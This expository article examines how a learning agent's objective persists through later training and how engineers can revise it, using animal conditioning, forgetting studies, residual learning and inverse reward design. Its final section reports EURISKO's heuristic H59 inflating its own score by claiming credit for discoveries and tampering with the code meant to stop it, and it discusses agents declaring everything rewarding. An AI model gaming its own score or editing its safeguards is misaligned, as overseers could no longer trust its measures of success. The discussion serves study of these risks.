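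They also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, which is a concern because the random seed could strongly affect what an agent preferred in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes. In one batch of 512 agents that differed only in their seeds, a single agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Averaging over many combinations of colours and shapes reduces this problem, so the overall patterns are more trustworthy than the accounts of individual agents. All the agents also used the same kind of network and learning algorithm. Finally, a coloured shape is a very simple goal. Its value might be the sum of the values of its colour and shape, but a more complex goal, such as delivering a parcel promptly to the right nurse, probably can't be valued by adding up its features.

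### Animals that drifted back to instinct

The model resembles a theory of animal conditioning by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if another signal already predicts the food. Animal trainers had also seen behavior that was harder to change. Keller and Marian Breland trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs and television, mostly successfully. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

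A raccoon was trained with food to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. With one coin, it was reluctant to let go but eventually did. With two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, although it earned no food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They began eagerly, but after weeks or months they started to drop the coins, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day.

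In another display, chickens were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but about a fifth of them dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor. Breland and Breland recognised all these actions as ways each species handles food in nature. Raccoons, for example, rub the shells off crayfish, and pigs root. The Brelands named the pattern *instinctive drift*, because the learned behaviour drifts towards an instinctive one even when this delays the food or prevents the animal from getting it.

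The paper is a report by two experienced trainers, not a controlled experiment. They picked their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures and give no counts for most of them. The paper is convincing evidence that drift happens and can be harmful, but it doesn't establish how common drift is.

The pig is only partly comparable to the robots. In both cases, a built-in tendency overrides behaviour that would bring more reward. But the pig's built-in *objective* was presumably to eat, and carrying coins served that objective well. The interference came from a built-in routine, which is closer to a predefined behaviour than to a reward.

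The weighted-reward formula also wrongly predicts that a hungrier pig, valuing food more, will carry the coins faster. When Breland and Breland made the pigs much hungrier, the rooting grew stronger. Ordinary habit doesn't explain the rooting either, since the pigs carried the coins properly at first and then took up rooting, which brought no reward. Perhaps the pigs came to associate the coins so closely with food that they treated them as food, and hunger strengthened every food-handling behaviour. A robot with Maes's activation levels could behave similarly if one drive raised the levels of both the useful behaviour and the behaviour that interferes with it.

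Engineers can delete a robot's reflex or change its reward with a line of code, but animal trainers can't do either with a pig. Instinctive drift is therefore a useful warning about robots that combine learning with fixed reflexes, but it provides little evidence about how a neural network responds to a new reward.

### Changing a goal by replacing a few weights

Engineers can also alter a network directly, and changing a small fraction of its weights is sometimes enough. In one preliminary experiment, a researcher trained an agent with about 5 million weights to play Craftax, a game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researcher then trained copies on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and moved some of the retrained weights into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, made the original agent do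 as well as the copy on the new reward.

This is evidence that an early goal doesn't always spread through a whole network and become impossible to remove. The transplant still depends on the slow learning described earlier, because the researcher had to retrain a copy of the network before there were any weights to move. Most of the new goals were also things the agent already did in the ordinary game, so the transplant may only have strengthened existing reflexes.

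The researcher also tried, without success, to change the agent's goal more directly by finding and altering its internal representation of that goal. Simple classifiers could predict the agent's likely goals from its internal activity, but they did equally well with the game information it received. Altering the activity did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no general planner that could be given a new goal.

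### When later training erases earlier training

Old goals do not always persist. Neural networks have a well-known problem called *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task ruins performance on earlier ones. Whether this happens depends a great deal on how the later training works. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained vision-language-action models on a series of simulated robot tasks without going back to earlier ones. The robot learned by trial and error and received a reward only for completing the task. They froze the model's original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

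To their surprise, the models forgot almost nothing. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, on one group of tasks:

| Method | Success on all trained tasks (%) | Forgetting of earlier tasks (%) | Success on tasks it never trained on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Demonstrations instead of trial and error | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Much smaller network | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
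| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The second row fits the softmax calculation. A robot that learns by trial and error can reinforce only actions that it tries, so its behaviour moves gradually away from what it did before. Demonstrations can raise the probability of an action that the robot would almost never have chosen. Hu and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and add that a large network has more room to learn a new task by changing weights that matter little to the old ones. Their measure of interference with earlier training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for the large network and 0.16 for the small one. The small network's forgetting score was only 11.4 because it had learned very little in the first place.

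Hu and colleagues were pleased that the models kept their skills, reasonably so when the skills are useful. But the same training method would probably also preserve an unwanted habit that the new tasks did not involve. Their experiments did not test what happens when a new task contradicts an old one, because each task had its own written instruction and the robot could follow whichever one it received.

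Sometimes a behaviour disappears while most of what produced it remains. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar and then on text with half of the rules removed. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a text.

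A model trained on English and French and then on English alone behaved in much the same way. It stopped writing French long before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after that. If Luo and colleagues brought French back before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately, but if they waited until afterwards, it relearned French much less well.

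Their explanation for the two speeds is that the model stops using a rule because every update pushes in the same direction, while it loses the underlying representation through random noise in the updates. If each update moves a weight by about $\eta$, the learning rate, then $n$ updates in the same direction move it by $\eta n$. Random updates partly cancel out and move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{n}$. To move a weight by a distance $d$ therefore takes

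$$n_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad n_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^{2}$$

Halving the learning rate should double the time until the behaviour stops and quadruple the time until the representation is lost. Runs on the artificial grammar at three learning rates matched this prediction. The result is about training on example text, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work.

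How a model first learned something also affects how well it retains it through later training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that mathematical skills learned from repeated solutions are easily lost in later training, but can return after brief training on chat responses unrelated to mathematics. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on general text, then music-related text, then instructions retained the music material better if they had already seen some of it in the first stage. Performance immediately after the music training did not predict this benefit, so a test at the end of one stage is a poor guide to what a model will retain after the next.

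These experiments measured skills, languages and grammar rules, so applying their results to a robot's objectives takes some guesswork. Suppose the hospital robot has learned to leave the ward door with the parcel still on its tray. If the hospital only trains it to find its way around a new building, the habit will probably survive, because nothing in the training contradicts it. If the hospital fits a sensor to the tray and rewards the robot only when somebody has taken the parcel, the robot should learn to wait, given enough attempts. But the old routine may still be largely intact inside the network. If the sensor later jams and registers every parcel as taken, the robot may go back to leaving early much faster than it learned to the first time.

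## How an objective can be changed without losing its purpose

A sensor on the tray can correct the hospital robot's score, but the sensor can jam. Other corrections have similar weaknesses, which suggests a pessimistic argument. A learner that only maximises its built-in objective will keep pursuing it, so engineers need another signal, such as complaints from nurses, to change its behaviour. That signal is incomplete too, since nurses don't see every delivery. And if engineers weaken the old objective everywhere to make room for the new signal, the robot loses protection from mistakes in situations where the old objective was right. If all this is true, engineers can only exchange one set of mistakes for another.

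### Testing the argument

Almost by definition, a pure maximiser has no reason to leave its objective. A robot that sometimes acts at random will depart from its objective by chance, but it then scores lower and learns to return. The exception is a program that can edit its own score. It has a reason to change its objective, but the change that raises its score most is whichever one makes high scores easy, which may have nothing to do with the intended goal.

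Correcting an objective requires further information, but not always a new signal. The designers may already know something that the reward leaves out, such as which situations they had in mind when they wrote it.

The new signal will be incomplete, but it can still make the robot's score more accurate. Suppose the arrival score is wrong for 10% of deliveries, and the nurses complain about half of these and never about a good one. If the robot treats each complaint as a failed delivery, its score is wrong for 5% of deliveries instead of 10%. A second signal does harm only if the robot follows it in cases where it is wrong and the old one was right.

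The argument is weakest where it assumes that engineers must weaken the old objective everywhere. They would have to if they could change only a single weight.

### A penalty for touching things

Suppose a robot loses $w$ points whenever it touches anything and earns $v$ points for pushing a box. The object ahead is a wall with probability $q$. Hitting a wall does damage worth 5 points, and touching a box does none. The robot should push when

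$$(1-q)\,v > 5q$$

But it loses $w$ points whether the object is a wall or a box, so it learns to push when

$$(1-q)\,v > w$$

The correct rule switches from pushing to avoiding at $q = v/(v+5)$. For the learned rule to switch at the same point, $w$ must equal $5v/(v+5)$, which is 1.875 when a box is worth 3 points and 0.83 when it is worth 1. No single weight is right for both:

| Penalty for contact | Pushes a 3-point box if the chance of a wall is below | Pushes a 1-point box if the chance of a wall is below |
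|---|---|---|
| 1.875 | 37.5% | Never pushes |
| 1.35 (halfway) | 55% | Never pushes |
| 0.83 | 72% | 17% |
| Correct rule | 37.5% | 17% |

With the higher penalty, the robot leaves a 1-point box alone even when it is certain the object is a box. With the lower one, it drives at an object that is 70% likely to be a wall for a chance at 3 points, for an average result of $0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 5$, or $-2.6$. The halfway value is wrong for both boxes.

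A penalty of $5q$ gives the right answer for every value of $v$, because it is large when the object is probably a wall and small when it is probably a box. The engineer does not have to weaken the protection against walls. But the robot needs either a good estimate of $q$ before it acts or a way to find out afterwards what it touched. OBELIX could have used its stuck reading to find out afterwards. If the robot loses 5 points only when it gets stuck, its average loss in each state settles at $5q$ without anyone calculating $q$, but it has to hit some walls to learn this.

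Neither version helps if the robot's sensors can't distinguish boxes from walls, because a penalty that depends on context can be only as selective as the robot's perception. If half the objects the robot meets in a given state are walls and a box is worth 3 points, pushing an object earns $1.5 - 2.5 = -1$ point on average, so the robot should avoid them all. With a sensor that distinguished the two, it could push only the boxes and earn an average of 1.5 points per object instead of nothing.

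### Adding a learned correction to a fixed controller

*Residual learning* leaves the original controller in place and trains a second program to adjust its output. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), the robot carries out the sum of two actions:

$$u = \pi_H(s) + \pi_\theta(s)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is a controller that engineers wrote by hand and $\pi_\theta$ is the learned correction, or residual. Reinforcement learning changes only the residual.

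The fixed part can be very simple. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019), it moves the robot's gripper towards a goal position $x^*$ by an amount proportional to the remaining distance:

$$\pi_H(s) = -k_p\,(x - x^*)$$

The constant $k_p$ is 1 for the two horizontal directions and 0.3 for the vertical one, so the gripper centres itself over the goal before it descends far. If the arm carried out each command fully, one step would remove the horizontal error and ten steps would reduce a starting height of 5 centimetres to 1.4 millimetres. If the socket were really 2 millimetres to the left of $x^*$, the controller alone would keep pressing the plug against the surface beside the socket. A residual that always adds 2 millimetres to the left would move the resting point over the socket, and the controller would still do everything else.

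Engineers can also make the robot start from its old behaviour. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) describes a team that held the residual, the learned correction to the original controller, at zero for the first million steps. During that time, the program learned how much reward to expect from the original controller alone. The first corrections after that were small and centred on zero. This greatly improved training, because the robot did not have to explore far from a controller that already worked reasonably well.

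*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on six simulated tasks with problems such as noisy sensors and badly calibrated controllers. The method consistently improved on the original controllers and performed long tasks with rare rewards that reinforcement learning alone failed to learn.

These results concern imperfect controllers and do not show that residual learning can repair a reward. If the reward penalizes all contact, training a residual on it just makes the robot better at avoiding boxes. Information about what was wrong with the reward has to come from a better reward or from a person.

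*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) trained a residual on people's corrections, which raised the original policy's success rate by 60% on one task and 50% on another. Small adjustments, made while the robot's own policy kept running, led to success rates 45% and 30% higher than corrections in which the person took over. The residual could also control force. In the last stage of a task that involved standing a book on a shelf, it pushed the book firmly against the wall and succeeded every time, while the success rate of a version without force control fell from 70% to 35%.

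Newer versions use human help more selectively. *Res-HIL* (2026) notes that earlier residual methods mostly left the robot to discover useful corrections by itself. In its method, people intervene in the states where the original policy fails. Singh and Caniot (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, also restrict when the residual can act. Their program uses the states just before people intervened to learn when to switch the residual on, and the directions of people's corrections to learn which adjustments are worth trying. Average success on three precision tasks with a real robot rose from 33.3% to 75.0%.

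The people's corrections used only a small part of what the arm could do. It had seven joints, but two or three combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections on each task. Trying ten values for each of three such combinations would mean testing a thousand possibilities, compared with ten million for seven separate joints.

In this method, the robot still uses the task reward to choose which correction it finally adopts. That is sensible if people are clumsy and the reward is accurate, but the hospital robot should put the correction ahead of the reward. If a nurse held it at the ward door until somebody took the parcel, the robot would treat waiting as one option to try, and the arrival score would then favour leaving.

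Some versions limit the size of the residual, which better protects the old controller. Suppose the avoid behaviour drives the robot back at 0.5 metres per second near any object. If the residual can add at most 0.2 metres per second, the robot can never drive into a wall, but it can't reach a box either. If the residual can add 0.6, the robot can reach the box but can also drive into the wall. A fixed limit has the same flaw as a single weight. A residual that switches on only in certain states avoids it if the robot can recognise those states.

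### A penalty for departing from the old policy

Engineers can instead let the whole policy change but subtract points for every departure from the original. For a single decision, the program maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain as much reward as it costs in extra penalty. This means that $r - \beta\log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$ is the same for every action the robot might take, and rearranging gives

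$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\; e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the old policy pushes boxes 1% of the time, and a new reward makes pushing worth 3 points more than avoiding them. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds of pushing rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and the robot pushes 17% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the factor is about 400 and the robot pushes 80% of the time. An action that the old policy never takes still has a probability of zero, whatever the reward.

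This penalty gives more protection where the old policy was more consistent, without anyone having to list the situations in which the old policy should be trusted. If a faulty camera makes the new reward count walls as boxes, driving into a wall also earns 3 points. If the old policy drove into walls only once in ten thousand times, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 the new policy does so about 4% of the time, compared with 80% for boxes. That is still too often, but the mistake in the reward does far less damage than it would without the penalty.

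The method relies on the old policy treating walls and boxes differently. A robot trained with the same penalty for any contact would probably avoid both equally. If it drove into each 1% of the time, the new policy would do so 80% of the time. The old probabilities measure how strong a habit was, which may not reflect how important it was.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced *inverse reward design* in 2017. The robot does not take the written reward as a definition of the goal. It asks which goals would have led a sensible designer to write that reward, given the surroundings the designer had in mind:

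$$P(\theta \mid \tilde r, M) \propto P(\tilde r \mid \theta, M)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible intended goal, $\tilde r$ is the written reward, and $M$ is the setting the designer wrote it for. $P(\theta)$ is how plausible the goal was beforehand. $P(\tilde r \mid \theta, M)$ is high if $\tilde r$ produces behaviour in $M$ that serves $\theta$ well compared with the behaviour other rewards would have produced.

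Suppose two goals are equally plausible. The strict one deducts 5 points for touching anything, and the lenient one deducts 5 points only for touching a wall. Both give 3 points for moving a box. The designer could have written either penalty, and chose to penalise all contact.

If the designer had a hall full of boxes in mind, the choice of penalty is evidence about which goal the designer had. Under the lenient goal, the robot earns nothing with the written penalty but would have earned 3 points with the other. If the odds of a designer choosing a reward grow exponentially with its results, the designer would make this choice only 5% of the time. Under the strict goal, the written penalty saves the robot from losing 2 points on each box, and the designer would choose it 88% of the time. The strict goal is therefore about 95% likely.

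If the hall contained no boxes, both penalties would have produced the same behaviour there. The designer's choice then gives no information about boxes, and the two goals remain equally likely. The written penalty is still good evidence that the robot should avoid walls, since the hall had walls. This makes the method attractive for changing an objective without losing its purpose, because it treats the penalty as uncertain only in situations that the designer did not consider.

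A robot that is unsure of its goal still needs a rule for choosing what to do. On average, pushing a box is worth $3 - 0.5 \times 5$, or half a point, so a robot that maximises the average pushes. A cautious robot considers the strict goal, under which pushing would lose 2 points, and leaves the box alone. The 2017 work combined the method with this kind of cautious planning. Caution keeps the old protection, but the robot will ignore boxes until somebody gives it more information.

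The robot also needs a record of the original setting and a list of possible goals that includes the right one. If its sonar can't tell a box from a wall, it can't detect that boxes are new, and it will apply the penalty with full confidence.

### Corrections that fit no known objective

A person can correct a robot arm by pushing it while it moves. Many programs are built on the assumption that such a push reveals which of the robot's known features the person cares about. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when the person cares about something not among those features.

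In their setting, the robot chooses its path by minimising a weighted sum of features, such as its height above the table. After a push, the usual program changes the weights $\theta$ according to how the push changed the features:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

$\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, $\xi_R$ is the path the robot had planned, $\xi_H$ is the path after the push, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If a person pushes the arm down, the total height falls, so the robot raises the weight on height and stays lower from then on. But if the person wants to keep the arm away from her body and the robot has no feature for that, her push may accidentally lower the arm a little, and the robot then learns to stay close to the table.

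Bobu and colleagues detect this by checking how much effort the person wasted. They compare the push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two, sideways and down, and the person wants the arm lower. If she pushes with a force of 1 down and 0.2 sideways, she wastes very little effort, and $\hat\beta$ is 25. If she pushes 1 down and 3 sideways, she wastes much more, and $\hat\beta$ is 0.11. The program converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, and changes the weights less when that probability is low.

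To test the estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm while it carried a cup, to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when computed as if the robot had the relevant feature, and close to zero when computed as if it didn't. Even pushes meant to correct unknown features noticeably changed the known ones, so a program that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach. Bobu and colleagues also report that their method reduced this unintended learning in a study with a physical arm.

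The method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn that the person wants it to keep away from her. It might also ignore a clumsy correction that did concern a known feature.

The check could fail more seriously in the box example. Suppose the only relevant feature is "contact with anything", and somebody shoves the robot straight into a box to show that it should push the box. The shove is an efficient way to produce contact, so $\hat\beta$ is high and the robot lowers its penalty for all contact, including contact with walls. The check catches corrections that have little to do with the known features, but it misses those that fit a feature that is too broad.

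### Purposes that steer built-in needs

The methods so far are meant to identify what was wrong with an objective. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) instead propose keeping some objectives fixed and letting the user add others. A *purpose* is what the user or designer wants. The robot represents it internally as a *desire*, which can be a *need* that the designer built in or a *mission* that the robot learned from its user.

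They illustrate this with an imagined robot, which shows how the scheme would work but is not evidence that it does. The robot has a social need, which gives it 1 point for being with a smiling person. It also has an energy need, which gives it points for being at a battery charger, and more of them the emptier its battery is. It gets 0.7 points if the battery is 30% full and none if it is full. The person sleeps at night and doesn't smile then.

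The user wants the robot to visit people during the day and adds a mission that rewards this with 1 point. The robot still spends some of the day charging, so the user adds a small reward of 1 point for charging at night. The robot should then start the day with a full battery and gain little from charging. The user doesn't change the robot's need for energy, so charging becomes valuable again if the battery runs low during the day. The user then adds a penalty of 10 points for visiting people at night. If the robot both visits somebody and charges during the night, it receives $-10 + 1 = -9$ points from its missions.

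Charging at night weakens the robot's built-in drive to charge only when that drive gets in the way. Whether the robot is still protected from running out of power depends on how it combines its objectives. With the added mission, visiting a smiling person is worth 2 points, and charging is never worth more than 1 during the day. A robot that always chose the larger immediate reward would keep visiting until its battery died.

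Baldassarre and colleagues offer two ways to set priorities. The robot can satisfy its most important desires up to a threshold before it considers the rest, which would prevent the flat battery. Or its priorities can change with circumstances, so that safety needs, for instance, matter more when children or animals are around. They recommend changing a desire's priority rather than its internal scale. In the box example, "avoid contact" would keep its meaning but count for less while the robot was moving boxes in an empty room.

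Somebody still has to notice each problem and add a purpose for it. The user in the example needs three purposes, even though the robot's world contains little more than people and chargers. The night-time penalty may also be wrong if a patient falls out of bed and needs help. Users who add purposes one at a time are listing exceptions, as engineers did before them, although users can do it while the robot is in service. The robot must also learn what each purpose means, and Baldassarre and colleagues don't settle how it should do this.

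### Systems that revise their own objectives

If people can't foresee every exception, a system might revise its own objectives. EURISKO, an early program built by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, came close to this and ran into trouble. It was designed to discover new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making further discoveries. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper, describes how the program gave each concept and heuristic a number called its Worth, from 0 to 1,000, and adjusted it according to results.

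This worked well when the results came from outside the heuristics. EURISKO designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and tested them in simulated battles. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because enough armour made ships immune to them. The program also exploited gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, although Lenat regularly removed bad heuristics and gave himself 60% of the credit. Even when EURISKO exploited the rules, a fleet had to win battles to score well, which was what Lenat wanted.

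EURISKO's heuristics could also work on other heuristics, where the score was easier to manipulate. One of the first heuristics it generated, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

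In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's profile of Lenat and his work, Johnson (1984) adds that the heuristic did nothing useful and had in effect learned to cheat. This required no intention to cheat, because EURISKO generated many heuristics and its scoring favoured any with a high Worth, however they got it.

Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the program had generated. Fortunately, it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted. Lenat also reported that attempts to let the program change its own control code had always led to bugs. He described these episodes briefly and didn't say how often such things happened, but they clearly show that a system can corrupt the measure it uses to judge its own changes.

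Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers agents that choose their own goals and addresses this danger directly. If an agent may choose what counts as rewarding, it could decide that everything does. Gershman proposes that an agent should pick goals by their *expected prediction error*, the amount by which it expects to do better than its current estimate:

$$U_g = V_g - \hat V_g$$

$V_g$ is the actual reward the agent would get by pursuing goal $g$, and $\hat V_g$ is its current estimate of that reward. Suppose an agent can already reach one goal, whose value and estimate are both 0.9. A second goal has a value of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.2. A third is impossible, and its value and estimate are both 0. The differences between value and estimate are 0, 0.3 and 0, so the agent practises the second goal. As the estimate for that goal rises to 0.5, the difference falls to 0 and the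 agent moves on. The agent can't gain for long by making everything rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match the rewards and the differences would disappear.

Gershman also gives a version that still puts some weight on reward itself. The agent chooses the goal with the highest $V_g - (1-\alpha)\hat V_g$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This partly reopens the loophole. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent could make every moment worth 1 point, the value would be 10. Even with a perfect estimate, the agent would score $10 - 9 = 1$, more than any of the three ordinary goals offers. Gershman suggests in a footnote that $\alpha$ might determine how susceptible people are to this kind of self-deception. In the main version, an agent can choose only which state to aim for, which limits what it can declare rewarding.

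Gershman presents this as a theory of where goals come from, with evidence mostly from psychology, and acknowledges that it is not yet a fully developed practical algorithm. The theory is not designed to keep a robot's goals close to what its owner wants. A hospital robot that chose goals purely by prediction error would stop choosing deliveries as a goal once it could make them reliably, even though the hospital would then want it to begin regular deliveries. Gershman notes that systems which learn their own training objectives usually tie them to an outside measure of task performance, so that the program can't simply give every output the maximum reward, but somebody still has to choose that measure.
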